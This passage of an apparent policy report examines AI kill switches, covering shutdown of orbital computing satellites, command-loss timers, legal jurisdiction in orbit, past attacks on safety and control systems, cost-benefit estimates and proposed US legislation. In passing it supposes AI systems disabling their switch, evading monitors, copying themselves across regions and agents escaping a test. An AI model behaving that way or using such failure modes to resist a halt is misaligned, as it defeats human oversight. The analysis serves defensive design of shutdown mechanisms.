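A permanent loss of control would be much worse. SpaceX estimates that a dead satellite starting between 550 and 585 kilometres would take 1.2 to 1.9 years to fall out of orbit, with a 2.7 to 7 in 10,000 chance of hitting a large object as it falls. If a badly designed halt permanently disabled 100,000 satellites, those figures would imply about 27 to 70 collisions. The number could be higher, because the estimate leaves out the area of the solar panels and probably excludes collisions between dead satellites. Each collision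 would also create debris that could cause more collisions. Near 1,000 kilometres, where the air is far thinner, dead satellites would stay in orbit much longer.

A halt should therefore switch off the payload and leave the platform running. This is safe only if the two are separate. The AI processors should have no way to command the thrusters or the switch on their own power supply, and the flight computer should not depend on them for navigation. If SpaceX used the payload's spare computing capacity to plan manoeuvres, stopping the AI would also stop collision avoidance.

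The platform would also need some power for heating. Radiators built to shed more than 100 kilowatts keep losing heat after the processors stop, and the coolant could freeze unless heaters or valves prevented it.

Nobody can reset an orbiting satellite by hand, so the payload's switch should stay open through reboots and power failures until the flight computer receives a signed release. Many satellites automatically restart equipment after a fault, so designers would have to exclude the payload from that routine during a halt.

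The operator could confirm the halt by measuring the current on the payload's power circuit with a sensor that the AI processors cannot access. Outsiders might be able to check with infrared telescopes, which SpaceX acknowledges can detect the waste heat from its satellites. If 120 kilowatts of computing stopped, the radiators would cool, and a telescope might detect the difference. Nobody appears to have tried verifying a shutdown this way, and observers would first need measurements of the same satellite with its processors on and off.

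### From a ground data centre to a satellite

Suppose a data centre on the ground receives a signed halt order that also covers copies of the model on Starmind satellites. The order would probably travel like this:

1. The data centre stops its own servers and forwards the order to SpaceX's control centre.
2. The control centre checks the order and sends a command through a Starlink ground station, which transmits it by radio to a Starlink satellite overhead.
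3. That satellite passes it on by laser. The command may cross several satellites before it reaches the right one.
4. The flight computer checks the signature and the order's number, then opens the payload's switch.
5. A confirmation returns by the same route.

A shutdown command could reach a satellite in well under a second once the control centre had approved it. Light takes about 0.07 seconds to travel 20,000 kilometres, roughly half the distance around the Earth, and routing adds some delay. People would take much longer to approve the command than it would take to arrive.

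The same laser network carries both commands and customers' work, so the network staff would have to either block all traffic except commands or leave the links up until every payload was off.

Competitors may also depend on this network. Starcloud, which eventually wants 88,000 computing satellites, has ordered more than 50 laser terminals from SpaceX, enough for at least 25 satellites, according to ISS Tracker's *Starcloud orders Starlink lasers for orbital data center network*. The satellites could then connect to Starlink without using Starcloud's ground stations. A halt signal for a Starcloud satellite might therefore have to cross a competitor's network. Authorities would then have one place to send an order, but a failure in that network could block the signal to both companies' satellites.

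#### Backup radio

Starmind's backup is a radio link for telemetry, tracking and command (TT&C), which operators use to monitor and control a satellite. Commands would go up at 28.6 to 29.1 gigahertz and replies would come down at 18.8 to 19.3 gigahertz. SpaceX calls these links "cold backup only", for use when a satellite's lasers fail, and says that normally no satellites would be transmitting by radio.

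A backup for a few faulty satellites might be far too slow for a whole fleet. According to SpaceX's *Technical Information to Supplement Schedule S*, a satellite must be at least 25 degrees above the horizon to use the link. At an altitude of 560 kilometres, one ground station therefore gets about four and a half minutes of contact on the best pass. Assuming for illustration that SpaceX had 100 antennas available and each needed a minute to find and command a satellite, reaching 100,000 satellites would take about 17 hours.

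Equipment in cold backup is usually switched off. If the radio receiver is off, a ground station cannot turn it on, so the satellite would have to do so itself after detecting that its laser contact had failed.

An AI system might also be able to send data out over the radio link. SpaceX told the FCC that it might use the link to send down AI results before disposing of a satellite, and the company says in its *Waiver Requests* that its command beams may carry other backup traffic too. Turning off the lasers might therefore leave the AI system with a slower connection to the ground. During a halt, the platform should accept only commands over this link and send only its own status reports.

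### Timers that act when no contact arrives

Many spacecraft have a command-loss timer, which counts the time since the last valid command. If the timer reaches its limit, the spacecraft treats the silence as a possible fault in its own equipment and tries alternatives, such as another receiver or antenna.

Voyager 2, an American space probe, shows how these timers can help and harm. In April 1978, its controllers had not sent a command for a week, so the timer switched the probe from its main receiver, which was working, to a backup that turned out to be faulty. The probe switched back to the main receiver, but that soon failed for good. The controllers could regain contact only by waiting about a week for the timer to run out again and select the backup. They learned to work around its fault, and the probe went on to visit Uranus and Neptune.

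An ordinary command-loss timer is designed to keep a spacecraft working. A halt would need a second timer, a form of permission to run, that switches off the payload when valid messages stop arriving. The two timers should have different time limits. For example, a satellite in constant laser contact could turn on its backup radio after five minutes without a valid message and stop the payload after 30 minutes, while continuing to avoid collisions. If the silence lasted for weeks, the satellite might begin to deorbit. These times are illustrative.

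The second timer should run on the platform, and only a signed renewal should reset it. If ordinary network traffic could reset it too, the system might keep itself running by exchanging messages with another satellite.

False halts would be common enough to plan for. In July 2025, a software failure took Starlink offline around the world for about two and a half hours. If Starmind had existed and relied on the same network, a 30-minute timer would have stopped every payload. Customers would have lost service, but the platforms would have kept running, so no satellite would have been in danger. The operator could therefore use a much shorter timer for a payload than for a whole satellite.

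### The duty to be able to stop transmitting

The nearest legal precedent for a kill switch in orbit is the requirement that satellites be able to stop their radio transmissions. The US FCC's rule, 47 CFR 25.207, allows any suitable means, such as battery life, a timer or a command from the ground. Article 22 of the Radio Regulations, an International Telecommunication Union treaty, requires devices that can stop transmissions immediately by remote command when the regulations demand it. Applicants address the FCC rule in their licence applications, and SpaceLink (2021) gives it a separate section.

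Both rules exist because a satellite that transmits on the wrong frequency can ruin the reception of many others. Regulators require the ability to stop transmissions to be built in before launch because nobody can add it afterwards. The same reasoning applies to a payload that may one day run a dangerous AI system.

However, these rules would not stop a computer in orbit, because a satellite's processors keep running when its radio is silenced. On Starmind, an order to stop transmitting might not even isolate the program. The Radio Regulations cover only frequencies below 3,000 gigahertz, so they do not apply to the lasers used between satellites, which operate at around 200,000 gigahertz. If a Starmind satellite normally transmits nothing by radio, as SpaceX says, the order would have no effect.

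A regulator could extend the idea by requiring every computing payload to be able to stop both by ground command and by a timer. The American rule already includes both methods but lets an operator choose between them. One old satellite shows why choosing only a ground command is risky.

#### Galaxy 15

Galaxy 15 was a television satellite that Intelsat operated in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, where a satellite stays over the same part of the Earth. On 5 April 2010, it stopped responding to commands. Investigators thought that a build-up of static electricity had probably locked up the unit that handled commands. The rest of the satellite worked normally, so its solar panels still followed the sun and its transmitters stayed on.

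Without commands, Galaxy 15 could not hold its position and slowly drifted east, past other companies' satellites. It repeated any signal it received on its frequencies, so it could pick up broadcasts meant for a neighbour and send them back to Earth as interference. Intelsat sent well over 100,000 commands without success. In May, it tried to shut down the transmitters with a much stronger signal, which also failed. Neighbouring operators had to move satellites, change antennas and coordinate their broadcasts as Galaxy 15 passed.

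Galaxy 15 took more than eight months to stop. In December, it lost its orientation, its panels no longer faced the sun, and its battery ran down. The loss of power reset the locked unit, and the satellite began accepting commands again on 23 December. Intelsat put it in safe mode and later returned it to service. In August 2022, it stopped responding again.

Galaxy 15 was designed to stop transmitting on command, but the fault disabled the unit that received the command. A timer on the transmitters could have turned them off within days, but only if it was independent of that unit. Otherwise, the same fault could have stopped the timer too.

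A computing satellite could fail in the same way and keep running its model. At an illustrative failure rate of one in 10,000, an order to halt 100,000 satellites would leave ten running, with about 850 chips in total. Operators could not rely on the battery running down, because a satellite in almost continuous sunlight could keep its power for as long as it stayed pointed at the sun. Automatically cutting power to the command unit for a moment whenever contact fails would reproduce the power loss that finally rescued Galaxy 15.

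### Whether orbit is beyond the reach of the law

Forethought warns that AI developers might exploit legal ambiguities about computing in space, whereas a data centre on the ground is subject to national and local rules. SpaceX's response to its critics seems to support this. The company told the FCC that satellite operations are "inarguably extraterritorial to the United States", and that the main federal law on environmental reviews therefore does not apply to them. According to RBC-Ukraine, the FCC declined to carry out a full environmental review of Starmind, citing an October 2026 policy that space activity takes place outside American territory.

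But being outside a country's territory is not the same as being outside its control. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States, China and Russia have all joined, gives governments two kinds of authority that matter here:

- **Article VI** makes each state responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies. It also requires the appropriate state to authorise and continually supervise what those companies do.
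- **Article VIII** says that the state that has registered an object launched into space keeps jurisdiction and control over it there.

A satellite in orbit is legally similar to a ship on the high seas, which is outside any country's territory but subject to the law of the country whose flag it flies. An American company that registers its satellites in the United States remains subject to American law after launching them. Starmind needs a licence, and the FCC has attached conditions to it.

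SpaceX's argument was also narrower than it sounds, because the exclusion in the environmental law covers only decisions whose effects fall entirely outside American jurisdiction. If an AI system in orbit broke into a hospital's computers in Ohio, some of the effects would fall within that jurisdiction.

American courts generally presume that a law applies only within the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise. In 1990, Congress passed a law to extend patent rights to inventions on American spacecraft. A law on AI shutdowns should likewise say that it covers computers in orbit. Otherwise, an operator could challenge a shutdown order while the system kept running.

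Companies can also choose where to get their licences. SpaceX refers to operators that "choose to license overseas". The treaty does not specify the appropriate state to supervise a company, and several could have a claim. A firm from one country might run its model on satellites registered by a second country, using ground stations in a third. The registering state has the clearest right to order a halt, but it may be the least interested in doing so if the harm is elsewhere.

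Enforcement is a bigger difficulty than jurisdiction. If the owner of a data centre refuses to shut it down, the authorities can send people to open the breakers. If a satellite operator refuses, the authorities can take over its control centre, but they would still need its command keys and someone who knew how to use them. A government that wanted to stop a satellite without the operator's help would have to arrange, before launch, a way to send its own signed commands to the payload's switch.

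A government would have even fewer options against a satellite under another country's jurisdiction. It could close the ground stations on its own territory and press the other government to act. Shooting the satellite down would create debris that threatened everyone's satellites, including its own. Forethought puts the cost of an anti-satellite weapon in the tens of millions of dollars, compared with a few million for a satellite. Even at $10 million per weapon, destroying 100,000 satellites one by one would cost a trillion dollars.

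## How the switch itself could fail or be attacked

A kill switch can fail to stop an AI system in an emergency, or it can stop one when there is no emergency. Either failure can happen by accident, or an attacker could cause it by disabling the switch in advance or using it to shut down computers that other people need. Failure rates and tests help engineers estimate the risk of accidental failures, but not of attacks.

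### Parts that every layer shares

An order can pass between a data centre, a power plant and a satellite only if they share some keys, software or links. The table's entries are inferences from the designs described so far.

| Shared part | What an accident could do | What an attacker who controlled it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Signing keys | Leave nobody able to send a halt command, and let every permission to run expire | Halt any site, or keep renewing permission for a dangerous system |
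| Issuing service | The same, until someone repairs it | The same, until someone regains control |
| Software update | Trip every switch at once, or leave every switch unable to trip | Choose which of these happens, and when |
| Chip or satellite supplier | Put the same flaw in every unit | Hide a way to trigger or block the switch |
| Communications network | Block commands and let permissions expire | Block the messages to chosen sites |

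Requiring several keyholders to approve each order mainly protects against a compromised key. It would not help if an attacker could install software that changed how the equipment checks approvals, so software updates need separate keys, held by different people. A flaw in a supplier's chips could take the longest to fix, because replacing the chips in a data centre would take months and nobody can replace them in orbit.

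### The Triton intrusion

In 2017, intruders took control of the safety system meant to shut down a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia in an emergency. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes how they reached it through the plant's other networks and installed Triton, malware that gave them complete remote control of the safety controllers. They could have blocked an emergency shutdown and then made other equipment malfunction. The US government attributes the attack to a Russian state research institute.

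Bugs in the malware exposed the intruders. The safety system shut the plant down in June and again in August. According to *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022), the system began a safe shutdown when a check of its code failed. Staff blamed the June shutdown on a mechanical fault, and the owners called in investigators only after the second one, InfoSec News reports.

The Triton malware caused two unnecessary shutdowns at the plant it infected, and it could have prevented a shutdown in a real emergency. The plant escaped damage because its controllers shut it down when they detected a fault in themselves. Equipment for halting AI should also trigger a shutdown when it detects its own faults, though an attacker who only wanted to cause disruption could then do so by corrupting the switch, without having to control it.

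The June shutdown also shows why someone should investigate every false halt before restarting. A false halt may be the only sign that someone has tampered with the switch, though better malware would have given no sign.

After August, the intruders got back into a file server to learn how the plant had responded. According to the US Department of Justice, they researched similar refineries in the United States between February and July 2018 and tried unsuccessfully to hack the company that owned them. Schneider Electric, which makes the controllers, fixed the vulnerability in June 2018, but some plants were still using older versions in 2022.

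Triton worked on only one controller model running particular versions of its software. Attackers would have needed different malware for a plant with different controllers, and the FBI warns that they could write it.

### The attack on Viasat's modems

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe stopped working. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), an intruder had entered the network that staff used to manage the modems and sent legitimate management commands to many of them at once. The commands overwrote data that the modems needed to connect. Large numbers dropped off the network within about 45 minutes, although the satellite was unharmed.

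The Record reports that US and EU officials believe the attackers wanted to disrupt the communications of Ukraine's government and military. The attack also affected users outside Ukraine, in Poland, Germany, Britain, France and the Czech Republic, according to *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)* from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre.

A satellite outage left the German manufacturer Enercon unable to remotely monitor or control 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe, with a total capacity of 11 gigawatts, according to Euronews' *Satellite outage knocks out thousands of Enercon's wind turbines* (2022). The turbines kept generating in automatic mode. Grid operators could still control them through other links, according to Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online following disruption*. Power Technology reported that Germany's cybersecurity agency expected no effect on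 grid stability.

If those turbines had needed permission to run through the same modems, the attack could have shut them all down. Depending on the wind, the grid might have lost several gigawatts, while operators in continental Europe hold reserves to cover a sudden loss of three gigawatts. A bidirectional halt should therefore never make a power plant's permission to run depend on a single network.

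The attack also shows that digital signatures offer limited protection, because an intruder who controls the system that sends commands can have it sign them too. Viasat had divided its network into sections, which protected some of its customers. The attack reached only one section, which another company operated, and the government and mobile customers whom Viasat managed directly kept their service.

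Recovery was slow, even though a factory reset could restore a modem. Viasat fixed some modems remotely but replaced others because that was quicker, and it had shipped nearly 30,000 by the end of March. Enercon had reconnected just over 95% of its affected turbines by 19 April, nearly eight weeks after the attack. Many of the wind farms had no backup link for monitoring, so Enercon began preparing mobile-phone equipment to provide one.

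### CrowdStrike's faulty update

CrowdStrike, which in 2026 began selling a way to stop rogue AI agents, accidentally crashed millions of computers in 2024. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, it sent a routine configuration file to Windows computers running its security software, and an error in the file crashed them. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that its automatic checker approved the file because of a bug. Staff trusted the checker partly because earlier files of the same type had worked.

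CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had affected about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). The effect was large despite this small share because many of the affected computers belonged to organisations that run critical services.

Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that had already crashed. Tully, Rao and colleagues explain in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) that someone had to work on each computer directly. About 99% of the company's Windows installations were online again by 29 July, ten days later, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

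The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, lost $5.4 billion in the CrowdStrike outage. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports that it affected all the airlines on that list and about three-quarters of the top healthcare organisations and banks. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* breaks the estimate down into $1.94 billion for healthcare, $1.15 billion for finance, $0.86 billion for air travel and the rest for other industries. The estimate includes only these companies' direct losses and excludes Microsoft's, so total losses must have been higher. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20% of the $5.4 billion.

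A bad update to a kill switch could do similar damage by tripping every site. It could also leave every switch unable to trip while its status light stayed green, and nobody would find out until the next test or emergency. CrowdStrike promised to release such files in stages, starting with a small group of computers, and updates to a kill switch should go out the same way. An urgent halt order can't be sent in stages, which is a good reason to keep it very simple and free of anything that could change the equipment's software.

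### Electricity meters as a national off switch

In 2010, utilities in Europe and North America were preparing to install hundreds of millions of smart meters, many of which could cut off a customer remotely. Utilities wanted this feature mainly because of unpaid bills. *Who controls the off switch?* (2010), a post on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, explains that British energy companies wanted to move customers who fell behind to prepayment without going to court. In a paper of the same title, Anderson and Fuloria (2010) warned that the meters would create an off switch for a whole country.

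In Anderson and Fuloria's worst case, an attacker takes over the central system that controls smart meters and orders all of them to cut the supply. The attacker then changes the meters' keys so the energy companies cannot turn the supply back on. Electricians have to bypass the meters by hand. Tens of millions of households lose power, some of them for weeks, and people die of cold or when medical equipment fails. Replacing the meters takes years. *On the security economics of electricity metering* gives £350 as a possible cost per meter. At that price, replacing Britain's 47 million electricity and gas meters would cost about £16 billion.

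This was a warning, not a report of an attack. But it fits an AI kill switch closely, because the switch, like the meters, would put remote control in equipment that millions of people rely on. The possible attackers would also be similar: hostile states, terrorists, activists, former employees and criminals. A criminal might be able to collect a ransom by turning off a few meters and threatening to turn off the rest.

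Anderson and Fuloria suggest several remedies, and some suit a kill switch better than others:

- Energy companies could share control, so that another company could restore customers after an attack. The same power could spread an attack if someone stole the second company's key, so they suggest requiring two companies, or a company and the regulator, to act together.
- The regulator's equipment could limit these transfers to a few thousand a day. That would slow an attacker, but at 4,000 a day it would also take nearly three years to restore four million customers unless the regulator raised the limit. A similar limit on AI halts would make the switch useless against a fast-moving system.
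- A backup key could stay offline in a vault. This protects against a stolen main key, though not against an insider who can get at both.
- Customers could have 14 days' notice before a move to prepayment, which would expose an attack before it took effect. No AI emergency would allow that.

They rule out an emergency "on" switch for every household, because people could use it to steal electricity. The owner of a data centre could similarly misuse an override to keep it running after a halt order.

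Their best suggestion may be to use the switch less. When electricity is short, a company could raise a customer's price tenfold for two hours instead of cutting the customer off, which would remove most of the need for a remote switch. Likewise, an AI kill switch should not also enforce licence fees, export rules or electricity rationing, because each extra use would give more people access to it and more reasons to press it.

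### An illustrative comparison of benefit and cost

A kill switch is worth having only if it prevents more harm than it causes. The numbers below are invented to illustrate how to compare the two.

Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an emergency in which stopping the AI system would avoid $1 trillion of harm. The switch has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1, so it works nine times out of ten. Its expected benefit is 0.001 × $1 trillion × 0.9, or $0.9 billion a year.

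Suppose also that the switch trips by mistake once every 20 years, at a cost of $10 billion, and that there is a 1% chance each year of an attack that costs $100 billion. The expected cost is 0.05 × $10 billion plus 0.01 × $100 billion, or $1.5 billion a year, so on these numbers the switch does more harm than good.

Two-thirds of that cost comes from attacks, so it helps to limit how far one can spread. Suppose engineers split the system into ten independent regions of equal size, and an attack can reach only one. An attack would then cost $10 billion instead of $100 billion. Mistaken trips would be ten times as frequent, but each would cost a tenth as much, so their total would stay at $0.5 billion. The combined cost would fall to $0.6 billion.

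However, the split also makes a full halt harder. If all ten regions must stop, and each region's switch works nine times out of ten, the chance that all ten work is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The benefit falls to $0.35 billion, and the switch still isn't worth having. If each switch's PFD were 0.01, the chance would be 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, and the benefit would return to about $0.9 billion.

| Design | Chance of a full halt | Benefit per year | Cost per year | Net |
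|---|---|---|---|---|
| One system, PFD 0.1 | 90% | $0.90 billion | $1.50 billion | −$0.60 billion |
| One system, PFD 0.01 | 99% | $0.99 billion | $1.50 billion | −$0.51 billion |
| Ten regions, PFD 0.1 each | 35% | $0.35 billion | $0.60 billion | −$0.25 billion |
| Ten regions, PFD 0.01 each | 90% | $0.90 billion | $0.60 billion | +$0.30 billion |

Making the single system ten times more reliable is worth only $0.09 billion. With ten regions, the same improvement is worth $0.55 billion, because each region's switch can fail separately. Regional switches therefore make sense only if they are very reliable.

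### What the inputs hide

The yearly chance of an emergency matters most, but nobody knows it. The single system breaks even if that chance is about 1 in 600, and the ten reliable regions break even at about 1 in 1,500. Either design would clearly be worth having at 1 in 100, but neither would be at 1 in 10,000.

The $1 trillion also includes only the harm that a halt would avoid. If half of such emergencies involved copies on computers the system couldn't reach, the benefit would halve.

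The 35% figure assumes that one region left running does as much damage as ten. This may be right for a system that can copy itself back into the other regions. If the damage were proportional to the number of regions still running, ten regions, each with a PFD of 0.1, would keep the full $0.9 billion of benefit and be the better option.

The regions may not be independent, either. If one attack in ten spread to all of them through a shared key or update, the expected cost of attacks would rise from $0.1 billion to $0.19 billion. If each of the ten systems had its own 1% chance of being attacked each year, there would be ten times as many attacks, and the expected cost would return to $1 billion, the same as without the split.

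The PFD covers only accidental faults. If an AI system disabled the switch beforehand in half of all emergencies, the benefit of the best design in the table would fall to about $0.45 billion, less than its cost.

The costs are easier to check against past events. The assumed $10 billion for a mistaken trip is less than twice the estimated cost of CrowdStrike's outage, and that estimate counted only Fortune 500 companies. The $10 billion figure could easily be too low for a halt that covered most large data centres. Assuming one mistaken trip every 20 years may also be optimistic, because Google's authorisation service failed in 2025 for long enough for half-hour licences to expire. If mistaken trips happened every ten years, their cost would double to $1 billion a year, and none of the four designs would be worthwhile.

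It is reasonable to expect an attack to cost more than an accident, because the attacker is trying to prolong the disruption. When an attack forces a hospital to use paper and other emergency procedures, they last more than 24 days on average and cost $10 million, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*. The ten-to-one ratio is a guess. The 1% covers only outsiders and thieves, not officials who misuse a switch they lawfully control.

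Averages may be a poor guide to this decision. A government might accept $0.5 billion a year in ordinary disruption but not a 1% chance each year of losing $100 billion at once, even though the second costs only $1 billion a year on average. The calculations also implicitly assign a monetary value to deaths.

### Hospitals, payments and a safe fallback

Data centres usually serve many customers, most of whom would have nothing to do with the emergency. The CrowdStrike outage gives some idea of what a sudden halt would do to them. Tully and colleagues scanned the internet-facing services of 2,232 American hospitals and found disruptions at 759, about a third. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 dealt directly with patients, including fetal monitoring, systems for viewing scans, and staff access to medical records. More than half of the failed services were either irrelevant to patients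 or could not be identified.

Most of the hospitals whose recovery the study timed were back within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days. The study measured which services stopped responding, not whether patients came to harm, and staff may have had workarounds that a scan could not detect. Even so, a halt of several days would probably be worse, because hospitals can delay an operation by a few hours more safely than by several days.

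A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* points out that trading, settlement and risk systems in finance may share the same infrastructure. Stopping one part of a payment chain could leave money debited from one account but not credited to another. If the AI system also runs in other regions, stopping one data centre could harm people who rely on these financial systems without stopping the AI system. The article recommends isolating the dangerous workload and freezing its task queue, but operators can do this only if they already know which programs depend on which.

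A halt would also cut many companies off from an AI model they use at work. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that this could disrupt such work overnight. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, said smaller companies are the most exposed because they are likely to depend on the same few models. Both men sell security products, but any business with one supplier faces this risk.

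A safe fallback could reduce this harm. When a provider halts a dangerous AI model, it would switch customers to a weaker model that it trusts more, or to software without AI. Suppose a company uses a model to watch for cyberattacks, and the provider learns that copies of that model are planning one. The provider would send the company's requests to an older model, with the instructions rewritten to suit it, and the company would call in human analysts. The provider and the company would have planned and tested these steps beforehand. Hospitals keep backup generators for similar reasons. Regulators could require AI providers to have a fallback for critical uses, since the provider would not bear most of the harm from lacking one.

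If a fallback halved the damage from both mistaken trips and attacks, the single system's cost would fall from $1.5 billion to $0.75 billion a year, and its benefit would exceed its cost without any regional split. Officials might also order a halt sooner if they knew that hospitals would keep working.

A weaker fallback model need not use much hardware. If a tenth of a service's requests were critical, and the fallback needed a fifth as much computing for each, the provider would have to reserve only 2% of its normal capacity, but that capacity must remain available after the halt. Stopping the dangerous model in software leaves its chips free to run the fallback, but cutting the building's electricity stops both. The fallback therefore needs its own building, power supply and licences, and must not have any of the dangerous model's passwords.

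A weaker fallback model will make more mistakes, and it would be defending computers during what might be their worst cyberattack yet. It might also share the dangerous model's fault if the developer trained both the same way. For something like drug doses, a simple program or a pharmacist would be a better fallback than another AI model.

### What each protection costs

#### Separation

The FBI advises plants to keep safety systems on isolated networks, lock up the controllers, and sound an alarm whenever someone has left a controller's physical key switch in the position that allows reprogramming. It also recommends one-way links for any system that needs to read data from the safety equipment.

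A kill switch that spans several layers cannot be completely isolated, because it has to receive orders. A reasonable compromise would be a small receiver at each site that accepts only a short signed order and cannot change its own software. Engineers would have to visit each site to update the receiver, which is slow and expensive but would stop a faulty update like CrowdStrike's from reaching every site within an hour.

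Private lines would help keep an attack in one region from reaching the others. Lines to 1,000 sites would cost $410 million at $410,000 each, the top of the range for links between New York substations and generators. In the example, confining attacks to one region saves $0.9 billion a year. If the lines achieved that, they would pay for themselves within six months.

#### Diversity

Using different equipment in different places limits how much one flaw or piece of malware can affect. Anderson and Fuloria thought such variety might limit the damage from errors and attacks in Britain, where three makes of meter and six energy companies made 18 combinations.

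Two or three designs are probably enough, because the first few bring most of the benefit. If an attack on one design reached every region that used it, two designs would cut the expected cost of attacks in the example from $1 billion to $0.5 billion, and three would cut it to $0.33 billion. A fourth would save only another $0.08 billion. Each design also needs its own engineers, spare parts and tests, and a full halt works only if every design works.

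If each site had two different switches, either of which could stop it, and their faults were independent, a PFD of 0.1 would fall to about 0.013. The chance of stopping all ten regions would rise from 35% to about 87%, adding just over $0.5 billion a year to the benefit. But the cost of mistaken trips would roughly double, from $0.5 billion to $1 billion a year, which would cancel nearly all of the gain before counting the cost of the second switches.

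#### Local manual control

A remote attacker cannot operate a button or breaker that works only by hand, but someone must be on site to use it. Keeping one extra person on duty around the clock takes about five employees. At an illustrative $150,000 each, that would cost $750 million a year for 1,000 sites, more than twice the net benefit of the best design in the example. Training the technicians who already work at large data centres would be far cheaper, and small sites may have to rely on remote switches.

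Restarting by hand also prolongs a false halt, which lasts until staff have visited every site, as CrowdStrike's customers found. Operators could keep enough trained people nearby to restart hospitals' and banks' computers first.

#### Drills

Testing the switch more often is the most direct way to cut its probability of failure on demand (PFD) from 0.1 to 0.01. For faults that a test can find, the PFD is proportional to the time between tests, so a switch that staff now test once a year would need a test about every five weeks.

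Ten regions would then run about 100 tests a year in total, and the $0.3 billion net benefit would allow $3 million per test. A full regional stop costs $1 billion in the example, so tests on that scale would be far too expensive. Staff could instead test one hall at a time during planned maintenance, after moving customers elsewhere, and combine the results. This would miss faults that appear only when everything stops together, such as an overloaded communications link, so staff would also need to look for those in less frequent exercises with simulated orders.

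Drills can also train people to recognise an attack. An exercise might begin with an unexplained halt and ask the staff whether to restart. When this happened at the Saudi plant, the staff decided that the fault was mechanical, which gave the intruders another two months.

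## Who may order a halt, and how the power could be abused

Ordering a halt requires legal authority. Several American proposals would create it, but none was law in late November 2026, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, is the most detailed of them. It would let the secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency, order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system. Before issuing an order, the secretary would consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, and determine that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

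- Something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system did something its developer or operator did not intend, and killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
- The system hid a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss of control.

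The definition of loss of control is very broad. A customer-service model that invents discounts to please customers might meet it, so a secretary who wanted a pretext for ordering a halt could probably find one in any widely used model.

The definition may also be too narrow, because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test. The bill describes red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents got out. A company could argue the opposite, and the two sides might still be arguing while the attack continued. The sponsor's posted text is dated 13 July 2026, eight days before OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible for the break-in.

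The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, but only if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The secretary would review these definitions every year. As written, they would probably miss the mid-sized firm in the Brown University scenario. The original developer might earn enough to be covered, but it cannot reach the adapted copy.

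A company that received an order would have to preserve the model and its activity records, tell users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The government would then check this, for example by inspecting the site. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, within 60 days.

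A company that disobeys a halt order could be fined $20 million a day. One with revenue of $50 billion a year, for example, takes in about $137 million a day, so it could pay the fine and keep running. The attorney general could also sue, which is a stronger threat because a court can jail people who defy its orders.

The bill requires companies to maintain a way to shut down but does not require drills. A company that discovered a technical defect in its switch would have 30 days to fix it without being in violation. The bill also sets no expiry date for an order and no procedure for restarting.

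The U.S. Congress record shows that the bill was introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. By 5 October, it had at least 11 cosponsors, including two Republicans, but no roll-call vote, according to the legislation tracker PolicyRisk. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

The next Congress may be more receptive. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin notes that Democrats will hold at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats. That is short of the 290 and 67 votes needed to override a presidential veto. He sees unclear signs that kill switches might attract majorities that large.

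### A switch that only the company controls

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require any advanced AI model sold in the United States to have a kill switch that its developer would control. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, the day before Kennedy sought to advance the bill, that the Senate had no timetable for voting on it or two other AI bills.

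On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to speed up his bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul feared that an open-ended mandate would reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into tools that analyse prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the proposal as another delay.

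The thresholds in the House bill address part of Paul's objection, because a small maker of prescription software would not have to build anything. But its product would still stop working if it relied on a model the government shut down. The bill would have the secretary consider moving such customers to a backup or an earlier model.

Kennedy's approach prevents officials from misusing the switch, and a company can usually act faster than a government. But the approach does not protect the public from a company that misjudges the danger. OpenAI's staff had authority over the test in June 2026 and decided to let it continue.

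### California's recommendations

California's legislature passed a similar requirement in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

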